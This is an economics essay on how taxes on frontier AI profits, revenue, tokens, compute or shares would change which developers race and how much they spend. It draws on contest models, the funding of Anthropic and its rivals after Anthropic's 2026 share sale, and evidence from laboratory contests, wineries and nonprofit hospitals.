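Suppose a developer must spend $30 billion to compete and has a one-in-four chance of winning. Winning would bring in $40 billion, and the developer values it at another $60 billion for non-financial reasons. Without a tax, it expects to lose $20 billion in money and gain $15 billion in non-monetary value, so it stays out. With a 50% tax and full refunds, the government bears half of the expected financial loss. The developer now expects to lose only $10 billion in money for the same $15 billion in non-monetary value, so it enters. It would enter at any tax rate above 25%.

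A profit-seeking developer facing the same cost and a $100 billion prize would stay out at any tax rate. The tax therefore changes who races by attracting a mission-driven developer, not by driving out a commercial one. The government also loses $10 billion on average, because it pays the developer $15 billion if the developer loses and collects only $5 billion on its $10 billion net profit if it wins.

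New entrants can also drive out profit-seeking developers by reducing everyone's chance of winning. Suppose competing costs $20 billion, all developers have equal chances, and an untaxed race can support five developers, whatever their motives. With a 50% tax and full refunds, profit-seeking developers would still find racing worthwhile only in a field of five or fewer, but mission-driven developers would find it worthwhile in a field of up to eight. If eight mission-driven developers existed and could raise the money, they would displace every profit-seeking developer, even though the tax would not change any profit-seeking developer's decision if the number of competitors stayed the same.

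Refunds also change how much developers spend. In the all-pay auction, where the highest spender wins, a developer that gets half its spending back can afford to spend twice as much. At a 50% rate with full refunds, a profit-seeking developer would spend up to $100 billion before the refund, the same as without a tax. A mission-driven developer with the same total prize would spend up to $160 billion, because the refund lowers the cost of pursuing its mission, which the government doesn't tax.

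| Who competes | Total spending, no tax ($bn) | 50% tax, no deductions ($bn) | 50% tax, full refunds ($bn, before refunds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two profit-seeking | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| One of each | 100 | 40.6 | 81.3 |
| Two of each | 100 | 80 | 160 |

The refunds double spending in every row without changing any developer's chance of winning. A government that added refunds to keep commercial developers in the race could therefore lose much of the slowdown the tax would otherwise cause.

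Partial refunds would keep out some of the developers that full refunds attract. If the tax rate were 50% and losers recovered half the value of their deductions, the developer facing a $30 billion cost would expect to be about $600 million worse off for racing, and would stay out. But the same policy would drive out a profit-seeking developer in the $20 billion race. Developers that are only just worth funding and developers that race at a financial loss both depend on the refund, and a tax authority can't easily tell them apart.

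### Which developers each tax would push out

A tax on profit above a threshold sounds safer than a tax on all profit, and Gordon and Patel write that taxing a true windfall does not reduce the investment behind it. They add that the current tax system has trouble capturing windfalls and that any real revenue may be years away. The reward for a successful gamble is also easy to mistake for a windfall. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish true rents, which investors expect in advance to exceed the return they need, from "quasi-rents", which look excessive afterward but only compensate investors for earlier spending and risk.

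In the $20 billion race, the winner appears to have made five times its money. If the government exempted the winner's $20 billion and a 10% return on it, then took half of the rest, it would collect $39 billion and leave the winner with $61 billion. A one-in-four chance of $61 billion is worth about $15 billion, so a profit-seeking developer would not enter. To avoid discouraging that developer, the government would have to exempt the first $60 billion at a 50% tax rate, or $80 billion whatever the rate. The $80 billion is the cost of competing divided by the chance of winning, so a developer with a one-in-ten chance would need an exemption of $200 billion. A single threshold would therefore discourage developers with a low chance of winning before it discouraged favorites, and among those with a low chance, it would discourage profit-seeking developers before mission-driven ones.

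A revenue tax takes the largest share of profit from developers with thin margins. If two developers each earn $10 billion in revenue, one with costs of $9.5 billion and the other with costs of $6 billion, a 3% tax takes 60% of the first one's profit and 7.5% of the second's. The low-margin developer might be a commercial company trying to win customers or a mission-driven one trying to make AI affordable. A developer that keeps its best models for its own use sells little and would owe little tax, so the tax would be lightest on one that wanted AI mainly as a source of power.

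Countries that import AI may have few alternatives to taxing revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates an economy in which foreign owners collect the rent as a license fee. Corporate taxes largely miss this fee, but taxes on digital services or on payments abroad capture it.

A fixed charge per token weighs most on developers that sell in bulk at low prices or give their models away. The writer Dave Friedman, in objections summarized by Wossnig, points out that developers decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. He also objects that the price of a token has been falling about two-hundredfold a year, which would soon make a fixed charge prohibitive, or trivial if lawmakers tied it to prices. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo has proposed a 10% surcharge on what developers charge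 for tokens, which would work like a revenue tax and avoid the problem of falling prices. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens used by consumers but not by businesses, so that the charge works like a sales tax. Consumers would then probably pay part of it through higher prices, which would reduce its effect on developers.

A tax on computing power raises the cost of competing for everyone. In the $20 billion race, all four developers value winning at $100 billion, and a tax that added $5 billion to each developer's costs would bring all four to the point of leaving. Such a tax drives out the developers that value winning least, whatever their motives, rather than those for whom money is the largest part of the reward. Korinek and Lockwood consider it a poor way to raise revenue for now, because it discourages useful investment. But it has an advantage over a profit tax for a government that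 wants to slow the race without favoring any motive.

Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, cites the economist Dean Baker, who describes the corporate tax as a partnership in which the government takes 21% of profits and shares losses through deductions, and who has suggested replacing it with a 21% shareholding. The Sanders bill would also collect a tax in shares, but it would not make the government the kind of partner that a Brown tax requires, because the government would pay nothing for its half. If a company raised $10 billion by selling new shares and gave the government a matching number, the investment would have to add $20 billion to the company's value before the private owners broke even. If the company spent its own cash instead, the government would already own half the money, so the investment would only need to add as much as it cost. The bill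 would therefore be hardest on developers that rely on new investors, as unprofitable ones do.

Voting shares also give the government some control, and control is part of N, the non-monetary prize, for a developer that wants power. Suppose the levy on shares halves financial returns and drives out both profit-seeking developers. One of the two mission-driven developers would then leave only if losing control destroyed more than two-thirds of its non-monetary prize. A loss that large is plausible for a founder who wants to run the technology personally, but not for one who wants to cure a disease. The government's control might also fade. Avi-Yonah observes that AI companies typically don't pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money and would lose influence as it sold them.

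Avi-Yonah would prefer a "golden share", which gives the government special control rights whatever the size of its holding. Britain has used golden shares to regulate privatized utilities, and the U.S. government has one in U.S. Steel. By itself, a golden share would reduce N for a power-driven developer and leave most of the money prize intact, so it would tend to select in the opposite direction from a profit tax.

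| Tax base | Which developers it discourages most | Effect on N |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, without refunds | Profit-seeking developers without other income | None |
| Profit, with full refunds | None directly, but it attracts mission-driven ones | None |
| Profit above a threshold | Profit-seeking outsiders with a small chance of winning | None |
| Revenue | Those with thin margins | Small, unless the mission is cheap access |
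| Tokens, at a fixed charge | Those that sell cheaply in bulk | Reduces it if the mission is wide use |
| Computing power | Those that value winning least, for any reason | None |
| Voting shares | Those that need new investors, and those that want control | Reduces control |

Exempting nonprofits would usually strengthen the selection effect. With a 50% tax and no deductions, an exemption would raise a mission-driven developer's prize from $80 billion to $100 billion, and its chance of beating one profit-seeking rival in the all-pay auction from 69% to 75%. But if the tax gave full refunds, an exemption could weaken the effect. The developer facing a $30 billion cost enters only because the government bears half its losses, so an exemption that also removed the refund would keep it out.

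### Whether frontier AI earns rents

A tax on rent can raise money without driving developers out only if there is rent to tax, and much of the research on taxing AI assumes there is. In Wossnig's simulation, the owners of AI collect about an eighth of national output in the main scenario, and a quarter or more in others. Wossnig assumes these shares in order to compare taxes, and they are not estimates of what any company earns.

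*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models how AI producers' rent depends on competition. Competing producers earn no rent, because competition pushes the price of AI down to the cost of making it. A monopolist earns rent by raising the price and slowing the spread of AI. When adoption begins, its profits are too small to compensate the workers AI displaces, but they eventually grow large enough to do so. If the frontier comes to resemble the monopoly case, a profit tax passed today would collect little at first and would affect developers mainly through the profits they expect to earn later.

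The evidence on today's developers doesn't settle whether AI development yields rents. The losses at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are consistent with either an absence of rent or heavy investment in a future monopoly. Falling token prices suggest strong competition, although margins can still grow if costs fall faster. Korinek and Lockwood think the market may become concentrated enough to produce large monopoly rents. They also mention unique datasets as a possible source of rent, since nobody can make more of them. By contrast, rivals can build more data centers and have trained competing models.

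Even if the eventual winner earns enormous profits, the developers as a group may earn no rent. Two equal rivals in the all-pay auction together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth. The winner's profit is a quasi-rent, because investors put up the money only in the hope of earning it. If the frontier works like this, every profit-seeking developer is a marginal entrant. A tax on the winner without loss offset would then drive some of them out or make them spend less, while a perfect tax on rent would drive nobody out but raise almost nothing. If the leading developers instead have advantages that rivals can't copy, such as better researchers or exclusive data, they expect real rents and could pay a moderate tax without leaving.

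Lawmakers might wait until there is a winner and tax it then, when its money is already spent and it has little reason to leave. *Some economics of mining taxation* raises the objection to this when it describes Australia's proposed Resource Super Profits Tax as partly an expropriation, because the tax would have fallen on quasi-rents as well as rents. A mine can run for decades on its original investment, but a frontier developer soon has to raise money for its next model. Investors who had seen the government tax the last success would demand a higher return before funding another, while a founder who cared mainly about the mission would be less discouraged.

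## The case that mission-driven developers depend on profit too

A founder who would work for nothing still has to pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and very few people can afford these at the scale the frontier now requires. Most developers get the money from investors, who don't share the founder's nonfinancial rewards. A pension fund with shares in an AI company receives part of the profit, but none of the credit for curing a disease or the power that comes from controlling the technology. A profit tax reduces what a developer can promise such investors, so it could stop even a mission-driven developer that badly wanted to race.

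The entry rule asks only whether a developer wants to race. Whether it can pay is a separate condition:

p(1 − t)M + W ≥ K

W is outside money, meaning money from a founder, donor or parent company that the developer doesn't have to earn back by winning. Investors supply the rest of the cost K and will invest no more than the after-tax profit they expect to receive. N doesn't appear in the condition because the developer's satisfaction doesn't repay investors.

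In the four-developer example, each mission-driven developer has a one-in-four chance of making $40 billion. Its expected profit is $10 billion even without a tax, so outside money must cover the other half of its $20 billion cost. Without outside money, both mission-driven developers would stay out at every tax rate, and only the two profit-seeking developers would compete at rates up to 60%.

If the mission-driven developers have outside money, a moderate tax may not make them need more of it. At a 50% rate, their commercial rivals have left, and each mission-driven developer has an even chance of keeping $20 billion after tax. Its expected profit is still $10 billion, so it needs the same $10 billion of outside money as before. The requirement grows only at higher rates, reaching $16 billion at 80% and the full $20 billion at 100%.

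### A race in which every team must break even

In 2020, the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri published a model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve any kind of problem as well as a human can. It is an all-pay contest, but unlike the all-pay auction, it leaves room for luck and for the possibility that nobody succeeds. The prize is worth 1, so every sum of money is a fraction of the prize. If a team invests x and its rival invests y, the team's chance of winning is

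p = a · x / (b + x + y)

Here a is the best chance the team could ever have, given its technology and know-how, and b is how difficult the research is for that team. If b is 1, a team that invests one unit and has no rivals gets half of its best chance. Each unit of investment costs the team c.

Naudé and Dimitri assume that a team wants the highest possible chance of winning, not the highest profit, but must expect at least to break even. This is a fair description of a mission-driven developer that lives on investors' money. The team's expected income is ax / (b + x + y) and its cost is cx. Dividing both by x shows that the team breaks even as long as

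x + y ≤ a/c − b

They call the right-hand side the team's competition coefficient, ρ. It is the largest total investment by both teams at which this team can still cover its costs.

Suppose one team has a coefficient of 8 and its rival has 5. The stronger team keeps investing as long as the total is below 8. Once the total passes 5, the weaker team expects a loss on anything it invests, so it withdraws, and the stronger team invests 8 alone. Under Proposition 1 of the paper, only the team with the highest coefficient enters, and nobody enters if no team's coefficient is above zero. Teams tied for the highest coefficient can split the total in any proportion.

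In Proposition 2, the stronger team seeks profit instead. Take a = 0.9, c = 0.1 and b = 1, so that a/c is 9 and ρ is 8. A team that only wants to win invests 8 units, which cost 0.8 and give it an 80% chance of the prize, so it breaks even. A profit-maximizing team with no rival stops at 2 units, which cost 0.2 and give it a 60% chance, for an expected profit of 0.4. The next 6 units would cost 0.6 but add only 20 percentage points to its chance, which are worth 0.2.

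Because the profit-maximizing leader holds back on investment, a weaker rival can compete. If the rival has a best chance of 0.6 and the same c and b, its coefficient is 5. In equilibrium, the leader invests 2 units and the rival, which only wants to win, invests 3, giving each a 30% chance of winning. The leader expects a profit of 0.1 and the rival breaks even.

Read strictly, Proposition 1 implies that only one developer will be at the frontier unless there is an exact tie. Naudé and Dimitri conclude more mildly that there will never be many serious contenders, and put the number at about half a dozen. Several developers are racing now, so at least one of the proposition's assumptions must be wrong. The leaders may be holding back to protect their profits, as in Proposition 2, or some developers may have outside money. Investors may also disagree about which team is strongest, since nobody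 can observe a or b directly.

### What a tax does in the model

Naudé and Dimitri propose that governments announce in advance a tax on whichever team creates the dominant AGI. The rate would be low if the AGI turned out friendly to human interests and rise to 100% for the least friendly. The tax falls on the prize without deduction for costs, so it lowers the coefficient to (1 − t)a/c − b. With a/c at 9 and b at 1, a 50% tax reduces the coefficient from 8 to 3.5, and a tax above 89% keeps the team out.

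They don't work out how a profit-maximizing team would respond to the tax, and no team in their model has outside money. The second and third rows of this table extend the model to those cases, using the same values of a, b and c.

| Team, racing alone | Investment, no tax | Investment, 50% tax | Change | Chance of winning, no tax | Chance of winning, 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win, must break even | 8 | 3.5 | −56% | 80% | 70% |
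| Wants profit | 2 | 1.12 | −44% | 60% | 48% |
| Wants to win, has outside money of 0.5 | 13.4 | 9.1 | −32% | 84% | 81% |

The tax cuts the mission-driven team's investment by more than the profit-maximizing team's, which is the reverse of what the selection argument predicts. The mission-driven team must break even and spends everything its investors will give it, so it has no margin to absorb a loss of income, whereas the profit-maximizing team was keeping two-thirds of its expected income as profit. After the tax, though, the mission-driven team still invests three times as much as the profit-maximizing team, and its chance of winning falls slightly less than the other team's.

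With enough outside money, the mission-driven team is again less sensitive to the tax than the commercial team. If it has 0.5 that it need not earn back, the tax reduces its investment by less than a third, and even a 100% tax would leave it investing 5 units. In this example, the two teams respond equally when outside money is about 0.175, or roughly 18% of what the mission-driven team spends before the tax. The exact figure depends on the values chosen, but the example suggests that a founder or donor can make a developer less sensitive to tax than its commercial rivals without paying for everything.

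The same is true when the two kinds of team race each other. In the example with the commercial leader and the weaker mission-driven rival, a 50% tax reduces each team's investment to 1 unit. The leader's chance stays at 30% while the rival's falls from 30% to 20%, and once the tax reaches 75%, the rival drops out, leaving only the leader. If the rival had outside money of 0.5, it would invest so much that the stronger commercial team would never enter, with or without the tax. Even without outside money, a mission-driven team as capable as the commercial team could keep that team out at any tax rate below 89%.

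Naudé and Dimitri also consider a second prize for partial success, such as a useful AI that falls short of AGI. For today's developers, sales of existing models play this role. Suppose a team's best chance is 45% for the main prize and 50% for a second prize worth a fifth as much, with c at 0.05 and b at 1. Its coefficient is 8 without the second prize and 10 with it. A 50% tax on the main prize alone reduces the coefficient to 5.5, and a 50% tax on both reduces it to 4.5. An ordinary profit tax, which applies to current sales as well as the main prize, would therefore make the race harder to fund than a tax on the main prize alone. Naudé and Dimitri recommend both second prizes and a tax, even though in their model second prizes increase investment and the tax reduces it.

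The proposed sliding tax rate would do least to discourage the most self-assured founders, because a founder who is sure that the AGI will be friendly expects to pay almost nothing. Investors would make their own estimate of the rate, however, so a developer that depends on them would have to persuade them that the AGI will be friendly. A government might also struggle to collect anything from the owner of an AGI that was both dominant and unfriendly.

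### Who controls and who pays

In the model, a team's response to the tax depends on whether it has outside money. The table shows where today's developers get theirs and who decides how to spend it. DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence publish no accounts, so their entries describe what was known in 2025.

| Developer | Who controls it | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with a trust that elects most of the board | Shareholders, business partners, customers |
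| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation that appoints the board, under the restructuring of October 2025 | Private investors, including Microsoft, and customers |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes | Alphabet's profits, mainly from advertising |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | Advertising profits and borrowing |
| SpaceX/xAI | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | Shareholders, SpaceX's other businesses, computing customers |
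| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang co-founded |
| Safe Superintelligence | Led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever | Venture capital, about $3 billion by April 2025 |

In most of these companies, the people who make the decisions didn't provide most of the money. Anthropic has separated control from funding the furthest, and it has published the most about how. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, describes a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and belongs to a company run by the seven co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors through another special class. Neither class entitles its holder to any profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class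 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that only one of the company's five classes of stock was for sale.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough of the founders have left. Either way, ordinary shareholders can't replace the board or force the company to put profit first. As a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI, Anthropic must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects. The experts quoted in AP's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think this gives Anthropic wide freedom to decide whether it is benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when benefiting society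 becomes costly.

Shareholders without control can still refuse to buy the next batch of shares. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists itself, Capital Group and Coatue among the investors who co-led one of Anthropic's private funding rounds. Such firms manage money for savers or governments that expect a return, so for them N is close to zero. The need to attract them may already influence how Anthropic presents itself. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that the company sounds as normal as possible.

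The founders' plans also depend on profit. According to AP, they have committed to donate 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. A tax that halved the value of the shares would halve these gifts, which are part of the founders' non-monetary prize.

### What Anthropic's share sale suggests

Anthropic needs investors because of the computing power it has promised to buy. Its October filing listed $321.4 billion in future lease payments and $265.6 billion in fixed or minimum purchases as of June 30, plus about $245 billion in agreements signed since then, according to 康 (2026), in *AI新創Anthropic現金逾1300億美元 超越輝達蘋果總和*. An amendment a week later put the total at $895.4 billion, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, says the spending is spread over the next two decades. The total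 in the final prospectus was about $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months.

Anthropic's income is much smaller than its commitments. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo reports that Anthropic blamed this mainly on $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) estimates that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for the commitments. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) points out that Anthropic is bound by its commitments, while its customers can leave at any time.

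Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50 on November 19 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The sale closed on November 20. The banks managing it bought all the extra shares they had an option on, bringing the total to 1.127 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The company received $91.6 billion from the public sale and another $26.0 billion from a private one (overfeed.news, 2026, *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering*).

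These figures give a rough idea of how much a profit tax would restrict Anthropic's funding. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so it raised $117.6 billion by selling about 8% of the company. If a new tax had taken half of all its future profits and the share price had fallen by half, it could have raised the same amount by selling about 16%. The founders would still have had 50.1% of the votes, because the Class F share carries that percentage however many other shares exist.

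The price also bears on whether frontier AI earns rent. Before the sale, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion from private investors. At $1.5 trillion, it was valued at almost six times all the money investors had ever put in, and at half that price the ratio would still be almost three. If that valuation is right, Anthropic is far from a marginal entrant, and a moderate profit tax would make its owners poorer without cutting off its funds.

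Investors could be wrong, and they could change their minds. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, describes fears of an AI bubble, lenders who see no clear path to profitability, and several technology companies that had recently abandoned plans to sell shares. A developer that is safely above the margin in a boom could fall just below it after a crash, when a profit tax would matter far more.

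### Investors with other reasons to pay

Some of Anthropic's backers also sell to it, whereas the funding reply assumes that investors want only a share of the profits. One of these backers, Google, is also a competitor, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud services. The private part of the share sale consisted of "Class N" shares, which Anthropic says belong mainly to strategic business partners.

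Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that spends all of it on the cloud company's services, and the cloud company makes $3 billion in profit on those sales. It expects its shares in the developer to be worth $12 billion, or $9 billion if the government taxes the developer's profits at 25%. With the tax, an ordinary investor would refuse to pay $10 billion for those shares. The cloud company would still invest, because the shares and its $3 billion profit on sales would together be worth $12 billion. A tax on developers' profits alone would therefore leave mission-driven developers with some willing backers, but would make them more dependent on their suppliers. A tax that also covered profits from chips and data centers would weaken suppliers' incentive to invest.

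Suppliers sometimes also help with borrowing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that company's debt, which totals about $35 billion.

Lenders don't share Anthropic's mission either, but a profit tax affects them less than it affects shareholders. A developer can deduct interest up to a limit, so the tax first reduces what is left for shareholders. Anthropic had $6.2 billion of debt before the sale. 金融界's *Anthropic手握超2300亿美元资金，CEO却还想借钱研发AI* (2026) reports that on the day the company's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hoped for a good enough credit rating to sell bonds. He also promised that day to slow down for safety whatever the commercial pressure. A profit tax might push a developer in this position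 toward borrowing. Bondholders have no votes, but a company that misses an interest payment can lose everything, so heavy borrowing would make it depend more on its sales.

### Who could race without new investors

Shareholders can't ask for their money back, so once a developer has sold shares, it can spend the cash whether or not the investors ever earn a return. In that respect, the cash works much like outside money. The effect of a profit tax therefore depends heavily on when it passes. If Congress had passed one before November 2026, Anthropic would have had to sell more shares or accept less money, but a tax passed in 2027 would come after the investors had paid.

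金融界 reports that Anthropic expected to have about $232.4 billion in cash and short-term investments after the sale. That estimate probably leaves out the extra shares the banks bought, worth another $12 billion. With no revenue, $232.4 billion would cover Anthropic's committed computing bills for a little over three years if they stayed at the rate of the first twelve months, or just over two years if they doubled each year. Salaries and other costs would shorten both periods. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level and all of it went toward bills that doubled each year, the money would last about two years and eight months. Anthropic could make it last longer by ending contracts it is free to cancel. SpaceX's prospectus, as capefearadvisors describes it, shows Anthropic paying $1.25 billion a month for computing power under an agreement that either side can end on ninety days' notice.

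The same contract brings SpaceX $15 billion a year from Anthropic, a direct rival of its own AI division. If a profit tax forced Anthropic to economize, SpaceX would lose part of the income that helps it pay for xAI's models. SpaceX also raised $85.7 billion from its share sale in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). If its AI division spent $30 billion a year more than it earned, that money would last just under three years. After that, Musk could draw on his vast personal fortune or on SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, and no other shareholder has the votes to stop him.

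OpenAI has no such reserve. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026), and Ortutay reports that it doesn't plan to sell shares to the public until next year. The March money would last about four years at a net cost of $30 billion a year, or about two years at $60 billion. These are only illustrations, because OpenAI is private and doesn't publish its cash balance. The nonprofit foundation that appoints its board owns a large stake in the company, but couldn't raise much money from that stake if investors had stopped buying the shares.

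Alphabet and Meta could keep funding their AI laboratories for as long as their advertising businesses stay profitable, because a tax on AI profits alone wouldn't reduce their advertising profits. At the end of June, Alphabet was one of two American companies outside banking with more cash than Anthropic, which then had $131.7 billion. Zuckerberg could spend Meta's advertising profits on AI for years without persuading any new investors. Alphabet's founders could do the same if they voted together, although the scientists at Google DeepMind, whatever their own mission, depend on Alphabet's willingness to keep funding them. The selection argument is therefore more plausible for a rich company under one person's control than for an idealistic start-up. It would still need evidence that this person cares about something more than profit, since a commercial company might also run its AI division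 at a loss for years in the hope of a later reward.

DeepSeek has been in a similar position on a smaller scale. In 2025 it relied on High-Flyer's money, so it could continue as long as the fund did well and Liang wanted to pay. Because DeepSeek is based in China, an American tax would barely affect it.

Safe Superintelligence is the purest example of a mission-driven developer and the weakest financially. Sutskever and two colleagues founded it in 2024 to build safe superintelligence and sell nothing until then. Its $3 billion could support a small research team for years, but would cover Anthropic's committed computing bills for about two weeks. To train models at Anthropic's scale, it would have to raise far more money from investors. It could offer them only a share of future profits, which a profit tax would reduce.

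## What happened in other fields when the money rewards changed

Under the entry rule, a tax on the money prize should leave a field with a larger share of people who want something besides money. No country has tried such a tax on frontier AI, but researchers have studied how financial rewards affect who takes part in other activities, from laboratory games to running for Congress. Britain has taxed North Sea oil and gas profits very heavily since 2022, and taking part in that industry can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

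### Students who paid to win nothing

The cleanest evidence that people will pay just to win comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests*, Sheremeta (2010) had 84 Purdue University undergraduates play a lottery contest in groups of four, where a player's chance of winning equals their share of the total bids. Each round, every player received 120 "francs", worth $2, and could bid any part of them for a prize of another 120 francs. Nobody got their bid back. Players who cared only about money should have bid 22.5 francs each. They bid 34.1 on average, so a typical group spent 136 francs competing for a prize of 120.

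At the end of the session, the students played once more for a prize of zero. They knew they would have to pay whatever they bid and would learn only whether they had won. About 42% bid something anyway, and the average bid, counting bids of zero, was 11.8 francs.

That last round works like a 100% tax on the prize. It cut the average bid by about two-thirds and made more than half the students stop bidding. It also shows the selection effect on a very small scale, since the students who carried on had bid more when there was money to win, about 45 francs per contest compared with 31 for those who stopped.

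Sheremeta calculated from the zero-prize bids that winning was worth about 63 francs to the average student, apart from the money, so N was about half of M. Adding 63 francs to the prize raises the predicted bid in the ordinary contest from 22.5 to 34.3 francs, almost exactly what the students bid. By the same reasoning, a 50% tax on the prize would reduce bids by a third, to about 23 francs, instead of by half.

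A contest can also select keen competitors without any tax. In another version of the game, students competed in pairs and the two winners met in a final. The finalists bid 47.2 francs on average, although the best bid for someone who wanted only money was 30. To test whether the first stage had selected the most competitive students, Sheremeta ran sessions in which a computer drew the first-stage bids at random from earlier ones. The finalists in these sessions bid only 35.3 francs. Today's frontier developers have already come through several rounds of fundraising and outlasted rivals that failed, so the field may contain unusually determined people before any tax begins.

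Students were also more likely to bid nothing when they had more competitors, doing so in 16% of cases with four players, compared with 2% with two. This fits the earlier calculation in which each developer's departure makes further departures less likely.

What students do with two dollars of free money is a poor guide to what someone would do with $20 billion, and some students may have bid out of boredom or confusion. Sheremeta tested for confusion with a quiz. Students who understood the rules better bid less, but those who bid more for a prize worth nothing also bid more for a cash prize, even after accounting for quiz scores. A larger problem is that the pleasure of winning a laboratory lottery resembles prestige, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who want to cure a disease or change how a country is governed.

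### Winery owners who accept a lower return

Owners of real businesses also give up money for other rewards. In *Love or Money*, Scott Morton and Podolny (2002) surveyed about 180 California winery owners and compared their answers with the price and quality of their wines during the 1980s. Love of wine was an important motive for 59% of the owners, and the lifestyle for 56%. Owners typically said they would be somewhat or very unlikely to sell at a fair price if they could earn more in the stock market.

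About 98% of the winery owners wanted to make some profit as well as cover their costs, although more than half had no particular rate of return in mind. On average, owners said they would invest somewhat more in the winery if their income from other sources rose tenfold. This supports the point that outside money lets people act on nonfinancial motives.

Winery owners with strong nonfinancial motives were more likely than profit-minded owners to make high-quality wine, and they charged more for wine of a given quality. Scott Morton and Podolny suggest that owners with nonfinancial motives may push down financial returns at the top of the market and discourage profit-minded owners from competing there. If the same happened in AI, mission-driven developers would concentrate at the frontier while commercial ones sold cheaper, less advanced models.

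The evidence for that displacement is indirect. The study compares owners with different motives and does not track whether profit-seekers leave the market when returns fall. Owners also described their motives after choosing what to make, and someone who starts making fine wine for profit may come to love it. In an earlier working paper, Scott Morton and Podolny concluded that the hobbyists' taste for quality "can prevent entry" by profit-maximizing firms. In the published abstract, they write more cautiously that the results suggest this possibility.

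According to the working paper, hobbyists also benefit their commercial rivals, because they charge high prices and so compete less on price than profit-seekers would. A mission-driven AI developer might instead compete harder on price, especially if its mission is to make AI cheap or free. Commercial developers would then lose income to it as well as to the tax.

Li and Gómez (2014), in *Does passion for wine matter*, repeated the exercise in New York, Missouri and Michigan, where 102 of the 244 owners they contacted completed the survey. Passionate owners again charged more, and critics at *Wine Spectator* magazine rated their wines higher, though that comparison covered only 16 wineries. On CellarTracker, a website where drinkers review wines, passion made no clear difference to ratings, but wines from profit-minded owners still scored lower.

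### Hospitals that don't need to satisfy shareholders

American hospitals are a closer comparison, because commercial companies and nonprofits both provide similar services that are expensive to provide. A nonprofit can make a profit but can't distribute it to the people who control it, so its managers don't need to earn the return that shareholders would demand.

Hansmann (1996), in *The Changing Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise*, illustrates the consequence with two hospitals that each own $100 million in assets and pay a 50% tax on profits. The commercial hospital earns $15 million a year and keeps $7.5 million, a return of 7.5%, just enough for its investors. The less efficient nonprofit earns $6 million and keeps $3 million, but it can reinvest that money and grow by 3% a year, eventually driving its rival out of business. It can do this without a tax exemption or donations.

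A higher tax would speed up the process. At 60%, the commercial hospital would keep only 6%, and its investors would want to sell the assets. The nonprofit would keep 2.4% but could still grow because it already owns its buildings and equipment, which play the same role as a frontier developer's outside money.

Most American nonprofits are exempt from taxes on profits and property, so higher rates affect only their for-profit competitors. Hansmann (1987) compared American states and found that nonprofits had a larger market share where these taxes were higher. Gulley and Santerre (1993), in *The Effect of Tax Exemption on the Market Share of Nonprofit Hospitals*, tracked hospitals' market shares over time and found the same for both state corporate income taxes and local property taxes.

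These studies measure nonprofits' share, which can rise because nonprofits expand or because commercial hospitals shrink. Harrison and Seim (2018), in *Nonprofit tax exemptions, for-profit competition, and spillovers to community services*, point out that a higher tax doesn't change an exempt nonprofit's own costs. The tax can bring in more nonprofits only by driving out commercial rivals whose customers are willing to switch.

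Harrison and Seim studied whether customers switch between commercial gyms and the YMCA, the main nonprofit in that market. They found that the YMCA and commercial gyms had little effect on each other's decisions to enter, partly because they attract different customers. In their simulation, making nonprofits pay property tax reduced nonprofit entry by 26%, and commercial gyms did not make up the difference. Frontier developers compete much more directly, since a business that uses one developer's model can often switch to another's. A tax that removed a commercial AI developer would therefore probably help its mission-driven rivals more than a tax on commercial gyms would help the YMCA.

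Tax changes seem to affect existing nonprofits less than they affect whether new ones form. *Now You're Tax-Exempt, Now You're Not* (2020) found that ending Florida's property tax exemption for nonprofit assisted-living homes had essentially no effect on how the homes operated, though there was weak evidence that they cut their total spending. The homes had already paid for their buildings, just as the leading AI developers have already bought many of their chips.

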